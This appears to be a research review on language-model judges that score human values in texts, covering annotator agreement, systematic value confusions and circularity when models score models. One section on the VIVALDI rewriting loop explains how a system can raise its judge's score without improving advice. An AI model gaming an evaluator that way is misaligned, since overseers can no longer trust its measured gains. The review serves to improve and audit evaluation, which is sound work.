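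Scharfbillig and colleagues recruited 66 annotators with research experience in values to label their own dataset of news articles and party manifestos in nine languages. They say that experts typically agree only about 0.10 more than non-experts on Krippendorff's alpha, but justify the expense by arguing that experts follow Schwartz's theory more consistently. Another 21 specialists, called curators, reviewed the labels and resolved disagreements to give each sentence a final label. Someone who tests a judge on the final labels alone can't tell which ones the annotators disputed.

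### Why the figures range from 0.20 to 0.75

| Study | Text | What each person decided | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakshit and colleagues | Advice written by GPT-4o | Which of ten values are present | κ = 0.75 |
| Han and colleagues | Two replies to one question | Which reply expresses a named value more | κ = 0.75 |
| Milkova and Rudnev, second expert group | Russian posts | Which of ten values are present | κ = 0.60 |
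| Chetvergov and colleagues | Short Russian texts | Which one of ten values fits best | κ = 0.58 |
| Milkova and Rudnev, experts | Russian posts | Whether any value is present | κ = 0.53 |
| Kostina and colleagues | Two-hour interviews | Which values are most prominent | α = 0.39 |
| Milkova and Rudnev, first expert group | Russian posts | Whether a named value is present | κ = 0.30 |
| Epstein and colleagues | Posts from X | How strongly each of 19 values is present | ρ = 0.20 |

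These statistics can't be compared directly, and the last one is especially strict, so the exact order means little. But the differences are too large to come from the choice of statistic alone.

People have far more ways to differ when they rate 19 values from 0 to 6 than when they choose between two replies. Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024) used a narrower task in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*. Their annotators ranked three sentences by how much each expressed one named value. Annotators ignored whether a sentence was for or against the value, and judged that in a separate task.

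Merging neighbouring values also leaves fewer distinctions to disagree about. When Milkova and Rudnev combined the ten values into Schwartz's four higher-order groups, the average kappa per category among the second group of experts rose from 0.49 to 0.56. They call this improvement substantial, but the overall kappa rose only from 0.60 to 0.61.

But a narrow question doesn't guarantee agreement. The experts who judged one value at a time agreed with each other less than any other experts in the table. Milkova and Rudnev suggest that an expert who rejected a value may have had a related one in mind but had no way to record it in this format. Since the two groups also read different posts, we can't say how much the format contributed to the disagreement.

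Requiring readers to pick a single value can make people who read a text the same way appear to disagree. Suppose two readers each see security and benevolence equally in the bakery reply. They agree completely if they may tick several values, but if each must pick one of the two and does so at random, they match only half the time. In the Russian study, at least one of the two annotators chose the reference label for 95% of the texts, but both chose it for only 61%.

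Training also affects agreement. Annotators who discuss examples together will settle on shared rules for borderline cases, so high agreement after training may partly reflect those rules. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) points out that these discussions give annotators information the judge never receives. The judge may then be marked wrong for breaking a rule that isn't in its prompt.

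The kind of text probably matters most for anyone scoring chatbots. Advice usually ends in a recommendation, which gives readers something definite to label. The post about nice plates doesn't recommend anything, and its author could be thinking of pleasure, family tradition or appearances. People may therefore agree more about chatbot replies than they did about posts from X. The 0.75 for advice is more relevant to chatbots, but it comes from two annotators, one subject model and one set of narrow definitions.

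### Noise, or different readings?

The disagreement could be noise. In that case, the text has a correct score for each value, and people miss it because they are tired, misread a definition or use the scale differently. With enough readers, these errors mostly cancel out, and the average is the best estimate of the correct score.

The other view, called perspectivism, is that two readers can disagree without either being wrong, because the values a text expresses depend partly on the reader. The same post can express humility to one person and not to another. Epstein and colleagues take this view and argue that majority labels hide real differences between people.

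Researchers can't tell from agreement rates alone why readers disagree. If 70% of readers see humility in a post and 30% don't, the 30% could be careless or could have a considered reason. To tell which, researchers need to know whether people give the same answer when asked again, or whether something else about them predicts their answers.

Epstein and colleagues found that for 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly participants held a value helped predict how readily they saw it in posts. Carelessness alone would not produce this pattern, but that doesn't necessarily make the differences legitimate. Someone who cares a lot about achievement may notice it where others miss it, or may project it onto posts that have little to do with it.

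Some disagreement also comes from the value inventory or the instructions. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) examined how annotators identified persuasive appeals to value in commercial documents. The instability was mostly in a few labelling criteria, and nearly half of the sentences covered by the criteria fitted more than one category. In such cases, it makes sense to rewrite the criteria before collecting more labels or concluding that readers have different perspectives.

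In *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts*, Milkova and Rudnev (2026) accept that a post may have several plausible readings but argue that definitions based on Schwartz's theory reduce false attributions. They found that language models differed in how they interpreted values. They calibrated the model that labeled the posts by studying its errors and repeatedly revising the prompt, which brought its labels closer to the experts'. They also used recurring errors to decide which labels an expert should verify.

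This calibration makes the judge more accurate if disagreement is mostly noise. But if readers legitimately differ, it brings the judge's scores closer to those particular experts' readings, and the scores don't estimate what ordinary users would see in the text. A researcher may still want scores that follow the experts, especially when the aim is to apply Schwartz's definitions strictly.

### How a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other

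The fine-tuned GPT-4o's scores correlated with individuals' scores at 0.294, while individuals' scores correlated with each other's at 0.201. The model's scores were 0.76 points from the crowd's average, compared with 1.11 points for a typical person's. A judge can get such results merely by giving the most common answer every time, so they don't show that the model identifies values better than people do.

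Suppose that, for every text, 70% of readers give one answer and 30% give the other. Two random readers agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If three readers vote, the more common answer wins 78% of the time. It loses when at least two of the three are from the minority. A judge that always gives the common answer therefore matches the panel 78% of the time, while a fourth reader matches it only 61% of the time. The judge matches the panel more often because it never gives the minority answer, even when the minority has a good point.

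Similarly, individual annotators in the Russian study matched the reference label 78.1% of the time but matched each other only 62.4% of the time. Two language models had chosen the reference label.

For correlations there is a simple formula. If people's scores consist of a shared reading plus independent errors of equal size, and two people correlate at $r$, then a judge that captured the shared reading perfectly would correlate with each person at

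$$\rho_{\text{judge, person}} = \sqrt{r}$$

With $r = 0.201$, that is about 0.45. This is a rough figure, because the formula is only approximate for rank correlations with many tied zeros. On the noise view, 0.294 is above the agreement between two people (0.201) but well below what a perfect judge could reach (about 0.45).

### Choosing the right comparison

If disagreement among readers is noise, researchers should compare the judge with the average of many readers. Two or three annotators are not many for a task as subjective as rating posts. In Epstein and colleagues' data, individuals agreed more closely with the group average as the group grew, particularly beyond three or four people.

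On the perspectivist view, a judge can only be valid for a particular group of readers, so researchers must choose whose readings matter and compare the judge's scores with theirs. They should also report how much the readers disagreed, because an average humility score of 3 could mean that every reader saw a moderate amount, or that half gave 0 and half gave 6.

Running the judge several times can't replace asking several people, because the runs differ less than people do. On the same posts, GPT-4's five runs agreed with one another at 0.65, while Milkova and Rudnev's experts agreed at 0.30. The runs varied more when only one expert saw the value, so their spread gives some indication of ambiguity. Kostina and colleagues compared the values on which four open models' answers varied across prompts with the values on which the experts disagreed. The strongest correlation, for Qwen3-30B, was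 a moderate 0.457.

A judge can be wrong under either view. Nobody saw tradition in the post about invisible disabilities, so a judge that reports it has made a mistake. Researchers can therefore report a judge's results separately for texts on which people agree and texts on which they don't. *Observational Equivalence* suggests a related check, which is to compare model–human agreement with human–human agreement and see whether both are low on the same texts.

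This check can reveal errors that people might otherwise excuse by saying that the task is subjective. Milkova and Rudnev report that GPT-4 tended to differ from the second group of experts on the values that those experts disagreed about among themselves. On conformity, for example, the experts' kappa was 0.27 and GPT-4's F1 was 0.37. But on hedonism, GPT-4's F1 was only 0.34 even though the experts agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.60.

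## Which values do judges confuse?

A judge that mixes up values in no particular direction mostly blurs a profile, but regularly mistaking one value for another skews it, and scoring more replies doesn't correct that. Chetvergov and colleagues looked for such regular errors in their July 2026 study of short Russian texts.

The study tested 21 models on 1,000 texts, 100 for each value. Phi-3-Medium often returned no usable answer, so the main analysis covers the other 20. On average, a model's first choice matched the reference label 68.3% of the time, and one of its three ranked choices matched 89.2% of the time. Gemma-4-26B had the highest first-choice match rate, at 85.9%. The models named in the results are small and medium-sized open models, so the error rates may not hold for judges such as GPT-4.1.

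### Most errors are near misses

Of the 6,153 wrong first choices, 50.9% were values next to the correct one on Schwartz's circle. Each value has two neighbours among the nine possible wrong answers, so if errors were spread evenly, 22.2% would be neighbours.

Models also use some labels more often than others, which could produce near misses by chance. To account for this, the team shuffled each model's wrong labels among its errors 10,000 times, without changing the number of errors on each value or the number of times the model wrongly used each label. Neighbouring values made up 24.4% of the shuffled errors, less than half the real rate. Opposite values made up 6.4% of the real errors and 10.8% of the shuffled ones.

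When the model's first choice was a neighbour of the correct value, its second or third choice was correct 87.5% of the time. For other errors, this happened 47.2% of the time. Two random picks from the remaining nine values would include the correct one 22% of the time. A researcher who keeps only the top label therefore discards many correct values that the model ranked second or third.

### Some errors run one way

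| Correct value | Wrong label | How often | Reverse error | What usually went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% | Concern for everyone became care for particular people |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% | The safety that a rule brings replaced the rule |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% | An inherited custom became obedience |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% | Pleasure hid novelty |

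The last column comes from the team's reading of 62 texts on which at least half the models made the same mistake. In 23 of them, the models mistook universalism for benevolence.

Models mistook stimulation and hedonism for each other, but their errors with universalism were mostly omissions. They rarely used the universalism label and found only 47.5% of the texts it applied to, but 83.3% of the universalism labels they assigned were correct.

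The prompt may explain part of this confusion because it didn't define the values. In ordinary language, "benevolence" covers kindness to anyone, not just to people one is close to. A model relying on that meaning would make the common error of labeling an appeal to help strangers as benevolence. Chetvergov and colleagues didn't test a prompt with definitions, so we don't know how much of the error would remain.

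Suppose a chatbot writes 100 replies that express universalism and 100 that express benevolence. At the average rates, a judge would label about 50 replies universalism and 111 benevolence. The chatbot would appear to favour benevolence by about two to one, and the same bias could distort a measured change in its values.

The models also differed widely from one another, which the average rates don't show. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B read universalism as benevolence in 80% of cases. SOLAR-10.7B read hedonism as stimulation in 71%, whereas Granite-3.3-8B made the reverse error in 66%. Models from the same family made only slightly more similar errors than unrelated models (average similarity 0.634 against 0.621, a difference that chance could easily produce). So a researcher has to test each judge rather than assume that it makes the same mistakes as its predecessor.

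Combining the ten values into Schwartz's four higher-order groups raised accuracy from 68.3% to 82.0%, but chance-corrected agreement rose only from about 0.65 to about 0.76. Grouping removes the confusion between universalism and benevolence, which are in the same group, but not the tendency to label security as power. In 55.5% of the errors, the model chose a value from a different group. Overall, the models overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0.

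### Why the Russian texts were probably easy

The team started with 70,649 texts, mostly about sensitive topics or from a collection of inappropriate messages. ValueLlama, the scoring model from GPV, assigned each a value. GPT-4.1-mini then labelled 43,165 of them, with "none" as an additional option.

The two models assigned the same value to 14,516 texts, about a third. GPT-4.1-mini labelled roughly 19% "none" and assigned a different value to the remaining 47%. Where ValueLlama assigned universalism, GPT-4.1-mini agreed 23.1% of the time, compared with 57.6% for power. From the texts on which the models agreed, the team took the 100 highest-scoring for each value, with no more than 60 from any one source. The test includes about one in 43 of the cross-labelled texts.

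This selection favours texts that are clear to language models. Suppose 600 of 1,000 texts are clear and any model labels them correctly 95% of the time, while the other 400 are borderline and any model gets half of them right. A judge would label 77% of all 1,000 correctly. If we keep only the texts that two other models both label correctly, about 540 clear texts and 100 borderline ones remain, and the same judge would label 88% of these correctly.

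The selection also removed every text for which GPT-4.1-mini found no value, so the test can't measure how often a judge reports a value in a text that expresses none. Because language models chose the reference labels, a judge that makes the same mistake as they did can be marked correct. If ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini both mislabel a plea for equal rights as benevolence, the test treats benevolence as the correct answer.

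### What the human check repairs

Two people labelled each text after this selection, and their answers can help identify wrong reference labels. For 50 texts, neither person chose the reference label, which the two models had agreed on. Excluding those texts raises the average accuracy of the 20 models only to 69.1%. On the 611 texts where both people chose the reference label, average accuracy is 70.6%, and all eight confusions that recurred across models still occur.

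About 57% of the errors are on texts where both people independently confirmed the reference label, so bad labels can't explain most of the errors. This is the best evidence that the confusions in the table are real mistakes.

But nobody checked the 28,649 cross-labelled texts on which the two models disagreed. Accuracy could be much lower on those texts, which are probably more like the ordinary replies a judge scores.

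The reported accuracies imply that models gave the reference label on about half of the 50 rejected texts, although neither person had chosen it and guessing would match only 10% of the time. This suggests that language models share some readings that people don't, though the sample is small and both people could have been wrong about some of the texts. That makes it hard to say why Gemma-4-26B matched the reference labels more often than individual annotators did (78.1%). Gemma may be better at finding the most common reading, or it may read texts more like ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini do. Scoring it against the human labels directly would help to show which explanation is right.

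### Do detectors trained on human labels do better?

Researchers can train a smaller model on human-labelled texts instead of prompting a general one. *CLAVE* (Yao, Yi and Xie, 2024) gives an early comparison of the two approaches and introduces a benchmark called ValEval. In its Schwartz section, a judge reads a chatbot's reply and decides whether it supports a named value, opposes it or is unrelated to it. Three annotators with degrees in psychology or a related field labelled each item, and their average agreement was 85.0%.

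The trained models learned from about 2,500 examples. Yao and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 items from the same source, 603 reworded items, and 399 items from a different dataset. Some rewordings kept the value the same, and others changed a few words to reverse the correct answer.

| Test items | Prompted GPT-4 | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | CLAVE with Mistral-7B | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
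| Same source as the training data | 53.8% | 76.3% | 75.3% | 60.2% |
| Reworded | 68.1% | 70.9% | 75.1% | 68.7% |
| Different source | 71.6% | 76.2% | 82.5% | 88.9% |

The three sets differ in difficulty, so only comparisons within a row are fair. Fine-tuned Mistral-7B beat GPT-4 by 22 points on the source it was trained on, but by less than 3 on reworded items and less than 5 on a different source. Most of its advantage came from learning how these annotators labelled this kind of item. GPT-4 and the crowd workers hadn't learned this, and both did badly on the first set.

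CLAVE tries to avoid this problem by splitting the work between two models. GPT-4 first reduces the reply to a general idea, such as "advocating for personal choice and autonomy in life-affecting decisions". A small trained model then judges that idea instead of the original wording. With Mistral-7B, performance fell by about one point on the home source and rose by four to six points on the other two sets.

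GPT-4's prompt on ValEval included a definition of the value, so its errors weren't due to a missing definition. In one case, a parent asked which alcohol to give a six-year-old, and the reply suggested a light beer. GPT-4 misjudged how that reply related to benevolence.

Some of ValEval's scores look suspicious. Three quite different prompting methods all scored exactly 82.35% on the different source, and one of them scored 16.46% on the home source, far below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. One possible explanation, which accuracy alone can't rule out, is that the methods gave nearly the same answer every time, and that answer was common in the different source and rare in the home source.

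### A harder test on political texts

Yeste and Rosso ran a newer comparison on 14,569 sentences from the ValuesML news articles and manifestos. They trained DeBERTa on 44,758 other sentences from the same collection and prompted three general models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral Large (123B). The main score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the 19 values, so rare values count as much as common ones.

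They also varied what the models could read. Some runs included the whole document, and some added two short notes from a set of 58 covering definitions, labelling rules and contrasts between similar values. A search program picked the notes closest in meaning to the input.

| What the model could read | Trained DeBERTa (base size) | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence alone | 0.260 | 0.215 |
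| Sentence and two notes | 0.273 | 0.241 |
| Whole document | 0.285 | 0.202 |
| Whole document and two notes | 0.314 | 0.220 |

The models in each row labelled the same sentences using the same 19 values and had much the same information. But only DeBERTa was trained on labels from the same annotation project, and some of its lead probably comes from learning that project's labelling habits, as on ValEval. Yeste and Rosso describe their scores for the prompted models as a lower bound, because the prompts included no worked examples.

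All of these scores are low, but they are better than they look, because a detector that marked every value as present in every sentence would get only about 0.06. They also can't be compared with the 68.3% from the Russian study, which used clear texts that each had one main value. Here about half the sentences express no value, and the judge must identify however many of the 19 values each sentence expresses, so the same judge could easily score far higher on the Russian test.

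Translation may add some difficulty. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) reports that only about 14% of the sentences were originally in English. The rest are machine translations from eight languages, which may have lost some of the cues that annotators saw.

Rarity doesn't fully explain which values are hard to identify. Tradition and interpersonal conformity (not upsetting other people) appear in almost the same number of test sentences, 196 and 195, but the best F1 was 0.458 for tradition and 0.133 for interpersonal conformity. In the Russian study, though, tradition was among the values that models missed most often, so a list of hard values from one collection may not apply to another.

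The notes helped the prompted models in every condition, even though the prompt already defined all 19 values. When Yeste and Rosso replaced the chosen notes with random ones, Gemma gained little or nothing. Explaining the particular distinction it has to make may therefore help a prompted judge more than adding general guidance. The notes could also cause errors. In one article, a note about societal security helped DeBERTa correct its label for a sentence on immigration and living standards, but with the same article's notes, it wrongly added societal security to a sentence about handling irregular arrivals.

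### Can Schwartz's circle correct the errors?

If most errors in the Russian study were near misses, a judge might do better with information about which values are close together. *Beyond Independent Labels* tested this on the same political sentences. The method leaves the trained DeBERTa model unchanged and adjusts how its probabilities become labels. Normally, each value gets a label if its probability passes a threshold. The new method compares whole sets of labels and picks the set $Y$ with the highest score:

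$$\text{score}(Y) = \sum_{k \in Y} u_k + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq Y} W_{ij}$$

Here $u_k$ is how far value $k$ is above or below its threshold. $W_{ij}$ is a small bonus for two values within two steps of each other on the 19-value circle, and a penalty for two values at least eight steps apart. Suppose universalism passes its threshold by 0.15 but the set already contains power. With a penalty of 0.2 for the pair, adding universalism would lower the total, so the method leaves it out.

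The annotators marked only power in a sentence about regulatory reform and women's retirement age. The threshold method also assigned benevolence and universalism, which the circle method removed.

It changed the labels of only 2.45% of sentences. Macro-F1 barely changed, from 0.293 to 0.294, partly because the researchers considered only settings that kept F1 almost the same on a separate set of sentences. The labels did fit the circle better, and the paper's combined measure of poor fit fell from 0.563 to 0.548. With the values in random order, that measure hardly moved, so the order of the circle carries some information. But labels that fit the theory better aren't necessarily more accurate.

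Describing the circle in a prompt didn't help either. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.243 with definitions alone and 0.240 with the circle added. Adding the circle also raised the number of labels it gave per sentence from 1.07 to 1.50, further above the annotators' 0.58.

Yeste and Rosso reported a score of 0.215 for Qwen, compared with 0.243 above, on the same sentences and also with only definitions to help it. The runs differed mainly in the prompt's wording and output format and in how much the researchers compressed the model to fit in memory. Together, these seemingly minor choices changed the score about as much as the two notes did.

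A stricter way to use the theory is to detect a broad group of values first and look for a particular value only if its group is present. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) shows why this can't find any value that direct detection would miss. If direct detection finds 60 of 100 sentences about hedonism and the group detector recognises 45 of those 60, the combined system finds only 45, though it may also make fewer false claims. ValueJudge has the same limit, since GPT-4.1 can't assign a stance to a value that GPT-4.1-mini left off the list.

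The circle is also little help with the most common confusions, which are between neighbouring values. It can count against an unlikely pair such as power and universalism, but it gives no reason to prefer universalism to benevolence. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, the share of wrong labels within two steps of a correct value rose slightly, from 19.1% to 19.5%.

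## What is circular about a language model scoring a language model?

Scoring is self-referential when the judge, the subject model, the test items or the reference labels come from the same or related language models. The study of Russian texts is one example, because language models chose its reference labels.

Suppose the chatbot that told the would-be baker to keep the job also scores that advice. If its training taught it to treat caution about money as plain good sense, it may not label the caution as a value. The chatbot could instead have written the baker's question, or helped define what counts as security. These arrangements hide different kinds of error, so each needs its own check.

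### A model family reads its own conversations

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, April 2025) is a very large example. This Anthropic study examined the values the company's chatbot, Claude, expresses in everyday use. From 700,000 conversations in one week of February 2025, a language model picked out the 308,210 in which Claude's replies relied more on interpretation than on facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then named the values in those replies. It had also written most of the replies, since 91% of the original sample were conversations with one of its two versions.

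Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote its own short labels, such as "intellectual curiosity", instead of choosing from a fixed list. It was instructed to look for places where Claude endorsed a user's values, introduced new ones, or implied a value by redirecting a request. This produced 3,307 distinct values. The most common were "helpfulness" (23.4% of conversations), "professionalism" (22.9%) and "transparency" (17.4%).

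The researchers had good reason to use a model, because it let them analyse many private conversations that people would otherwise have had to read. They also report that human reviewers found the extracted values accurate 98.8% of the time.

The 98.8% figure makes it unlikely that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was inventing values. But it only measures how often the listed values fit, so a model could score just as well while leaving many values out. Accepting a label is also much easier than independently choosing the same one. "Helpfulness" fits almost any reply from a chatbot, and a reviewer could accept "professionalism" for a reply they would have labelled "caution" themselves. So the figure isn't comparable with the much lower agreement between people who label texts separately.

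The circularity matters most when the labels seem to confirm that training worked. Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest. Huang and colleagues note that many of the extracted values fit under those three headings, and take this as a sign that Claude generally behaves as intended. But Claude, which has that training, also chose the labels, and it might describe any competent assistant in the same terms. Researchers could test this by having Claude label another company's chatbot and having that company's model label Claude. If "helpfulness" came first every time, its high rank would be little evidence about Claude in particular.

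The study also found that when a user expresses a value such as "authenticity", Claude often expresses the same value in response. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled the values of both the user and Claude. If it reads authenticity into a conversation about a wedding speech, it may credit both with that value, and the match would then come from its labeling. This risk is reduced by a stricter rule for users, which let the model list only values they stated explicitly. The rule is partly why the model found no user values in 54.9% of conversations but no Claude values in only 1.4%.

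### One model writes the questions and scores the answers

In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (September 2026), Zhang, Xiao and colleagues gave ten models dilemmas in which two of Schwartz's values conflict. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The researchers designed 36 templates covering 12 pairs of values. GPT-4o turned the templates into 1,440 questions and later scored the answers. It wasn't one of the ten models, so it never scored its own answers.

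GPT-4o gave each answer two scores for each of the two values in the conflict. The similarity score, from 1 to 6, rates how much the author of the answer resembles a person for whom the value is a core guiding principle. The valence score, from −2 to +2, rates how strongly the answer criticises or defends the value.

Similarity and valence scores can give different results. When the researchers assigned a role that favoured power, the models' similarity scores for power rose. But when they asked the models to discuss the benefits of power, the average valence was roughly neutral, at −0.06. A model can evidently argue for a powerful person's interests without praising power itself.

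One template shows how using GPT-4o both to write scenes and to score advice could hide an error. An athlete about to break a world record sees a rival collapse, and stopping to help means losing the record. The researchers treat helping as benevolence, although their definition limits benevolence to people with whom one is in frequent personal contact. GPT-4o could write the scene as a test of kindness to anyone in need, and then score advice to stop and help as strongly benevolent. The score would match the scene even though both depart from the definition.

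The researchers limited this risk by fixing the values and basic plot in each template, leaving GPT-4o to write the narrative. They also found little overlap in wording between questions from the same template (0.188 on average, where 1 means identical). This shows that GPT-4o wasn't repeating itself, but not that the questions test the intended values.

To check the scores, the team gave each subject model the 40-item questionnaire and had GPT-4o score the answers for similarity. Each answer contains a self-rating from 1 to 6 and a sentence or two of reasons. GPT-4o's scores correlated with the self-ratings at 0.874 on average. If GPT-4o was given the whole answer, it could have gotten a high correlation largely by copying the number. If it was given only the reasons, the result shows that it can infer roughly how highly a model rated itself from the model's explanation. That is much easier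 than scoring advice about a dilemma, and no person took part in the comparison.

A second check did involve people. Three data science undergraduates and another judge, Qwen3.6-plus, scored 150 replies from six of the ten models. The correlations ranged from 0.735 to 0.804:

| Raters | Similarity | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and a person | 0.748 | 0.735 |
| Two people | 0.760 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3.6-plus | 0.804 | 0.774 |

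GPT-4o agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another. This is the study's best evidence for its scores, but the scores could still contain errors. If people's disagreements are only noise, a perfect judge would correlate with each person at about 0.87 (the square root of 0.760, the correlation between people).

These correlations may also be higher than they would be for ordinary advice. For many of the study's replies, the model was instructed to argue for one side or to discuss a value's benefits or drawbacks. Such replies tend to score very high or very low, and a wide spread of scores makes a high correlation more likely.

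None of the figures measures how good the questions were. Every rater scored replies to questions that GPT-4o had written, so a badly written dilemma would affect all the raters' scores alike.

### Language models decide what a survey item measures

Language models can also affect a result without scoring any replies. *Do LLMs Have Values?*, by a different team (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), compared 106 language models with about 95,000 people who had taken the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes to religion, politics, work and other topics. The models answered 242 of the survey's questions by choosing from the same options as people.

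To turn the answers into scores for Schwartz's ten values, the team first had to decide which values each question measures. They had five models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1) label every question and took the majority vote. At least four of the five were also subject models.

One question asks how important friends are in the respondent's life. All five models assigned it to stimulation and conformity, and the team treats unanimous votes as the most reliable. But Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire puts loyalty to friends under benevolence. Stimulation is defensible, since friends can make life more exciting, but it is hard to see why valuing one's friends would show conformity, the wish to restrain impulses and follow norms.

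Under this mapping, anyone who says that friends are "very important" gets the maximum score on that question for both stimulation and conformity. Each value's score is an average over many questions, so one doubtful assignment may not change it much. But if the five models share a mistaken idea of stimulation, they will probably make similar mistakes on other questions, and these won't average out.

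The same mapping applies to people and models, so a mistake in it can't create a difference between them if they give the same answers, but it can mislabel a real difference. According to *Do LLMs Have Values?*, the larger commercial models are mostly closest to a group of people with very high scores for stimulation, power and self-direction. If those models say that friends are very important more often than people do, part of their stimulation score reflects the importance they give to friends.

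### The judge guides the rewriting

Rakshit and colleagues also used ValueJudge, which detects values and then assigns stances, in VIVALDI. This system rewrites advice to bring it closer to the values a model states it would encourage. They tested VIVALDI on GPT-4o, which stated the values and wrote the original advice.

The version that works directly on the finished advice has these steps:

1. ValueJudge labels the values in GPT-4o's advice.
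2. An auditor compares the labels with GPT-4o's stated values and lists the mismatches, such as a missing value.
3. A planning model turns the mismatches into instructions, and a rewriting model follows them.
4. ValueJudge labels the new version, and the system keeps it if its alignment score is at least as high as the best so far.

The judge used in the rewriting loop also measured the gains. Rakshit and colleagues call it ValueExtractor in the loop and ValueJudge in the final assessment, but they confirm that both names refer to the same pipeline. By its scores, alignment rose from 0.451 to 0.539 with one rewrite and to 0.577 with up to two.

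A system that keeps the revisions its judge scores higher can raise the score without improving the advice. If the judge labels any mention of savings as security, a rewriter can fix "missing security" by adding a sentence about savings, even if the recommendation stays the same. A final assessment by the same judge would repeat the error and show an improvement.

Rakshit and colleagues therefore also had human annotators compare replies blind. The annotators saw the target values and two unlabelled replies to the same situation, the original and a rewrite, and chose the one that better matched the values. Leaving out ties, they preferred the rewrite 68.0% of the time with one round of rewriting and 65.2% with up to two. So people could see at least some of the improvement.

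The second round raised the judge's score by a further 0.038, but people's preference for the rewrites didn't increase. We would expect this if later rounds mostly fit the advice to the judge's habits. This is only weak evidence, though, because the test covered 60 situations, so each percentage is based on at most 60 comparisons, and annotators never compared the two rewritten versions directly.

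### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

Researchers who distrust one judge often add another and report how well the two agree. A simple model shows why this can mislead. Suppose each judge's score for a text has three independent parts:

$$S_A = T + E + P_A \qquad S_B = T + E + P_B$$

$T$ is the true content of the text. $E$ is shared error, which both judges make, perhaps because they learned the same everyday meaning of "benevolence". $P_A$ and $P_B$ are private errors, each made by only one judge.

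Let the true content have a variance of 0.5, the shared error 0.3 and each private error 0.2, so that each score has a total variance of 1. The judges have the true content and the shared error in common, so their scores correlate at

$$\frac{0.5 + 0.3}{1} = 0.8$$

True content explains only half of the variance in either judge's scores, although a correlation of 0.8 looks like strong support. The correlation would also be 0.8 if true content explained 80% of the variance and the judges shared no error. Nobody could tell the two cases apart from the judges' scores alone.

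More judges don't solve the problem. Averaging $n$ of them shrinks the private errors but leaves the shared error untouched, so the share of variance that true content explains is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2/n}$$

With five judges this is about 60%, and adding more judges can never raise it above 62.5%. Yet the averages of two separate panels of five would correlate at 0.95. The unanimous vote on the question about friends may be an example of such agreement.

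With the same numbers, a second judge would be a poor check on a system like VIVALDI. Suppose a rewriter produces two drafts and keeps the one that judge A scores higher. If scores follow a normal distribution, the chosen draft will average about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean with judge A and 0.45 with judge B, which seems to confirm 80% of the gain. But the true content will have improved by only 0.28, half the gain in judge A's score.

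Comparing the judges' scores with human readers' scores can reveal errors the judges share, if the readers don't make the same errors. In the example with shared error, each judge's scores would correlate at 0.71 with the average scores of a large group of readers. Without shared error, the correlation would be 0.89.

The value-conflict study by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues allows a rough estimate of whether two real judges, GPT-4o and Qwen3.6-plus, share errors. GPT-4o's similarity scores correlated with individual people's at 0.748, and people's scores correlated with one another's at 0.760. If people's errors are independent, GPT-4o's scores correlate with people's shared reading at 0.748 / √0.760, or about 0.86. If Qwen3.6-plus is equally close to that reading and the two judges have no errors in common, their scores would correlate at 0.86², or about 0.74. The actual correlation was 0.804.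 For valence, the same calculation gives 0.71, and the actual correlation was 0.774.

On these assumptions, about 7% of the variance in each judge's scores is shared with the other judge but not with people, much less than the 30% in the invented example. The estimate is fragile because it comes from 150 replies and three annotators, and it would shrink if Qwen3.6-plus were closer to people's reading than GPT-4o was. It also excludes any mistake that the judges and the students all made, such as treating help for a stranger as benevolence.

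In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of research on evaluating language models, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reach a similar conclusion. They warn that when models evaluate other models' evaluations, the results can become more consistent while moving away from human judgement. They argue that agreement among model judges is therefore not enough to validate them, and that researchers should compare the judges' scores with people's or test the judges on tasks that have checkable answers.

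### Is such scoring circular by construction?

In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) make the much stronger claim that using one language model to evaluate another is "circular by construction", and that neither a better model nor a calibrated judge can fix it.

Romanchuk and Bondar's main example is an AI agent that consults a tool. Some tools observe the world, such as by looking up a database record. Others pass the question to a second language model. Agent software often stores both kinds of result in the same way, which gives a guess such as "high risk" the same standing as an observation. They call this semantic laundering, meaning that a poorly supported claim gains authority by passing through a trusted channel, without any new evidence.

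They define a claim's support as the chain of reasoning that connects it to observations. A further step adds support only if it brings in new observations or new rules of inference that someone has independently validated. They then make three assumptions about the software:

- It treats the agent's statements and the tool's results as the same kind of thing.
- It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
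- It lets statements from language models affect how far it trusts other statements.

Under these assumptions, one language model's statement can become the evidence for another's. Using a stronger second model does not change this, because even an ideal language model produces statements, not observations.

The argument identifies a real mistake in value scoring, which is to treat a judge's score as a measurement. This is easy to do once a score like "security: 5" is in a spreadsheet, but the score is still only a model's claim about a text, even if a second model approves it.

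But the argument applies less well to value scoring than to their agent. In their example, the second model's output serves as evidence for a claim the first model made about the world. A value judge describes the advice to keep the job without assessing whether it is right. People can read the advice themselves and check the description without relying on either model.

The main reply to the circularity objection is that researchers can calibrate any instrument on outside evidence. Someone can compare a thermometer's readings with known temperatures, work out how far off they are, and correct later readings, even though the thermometer doesn't understand heat.

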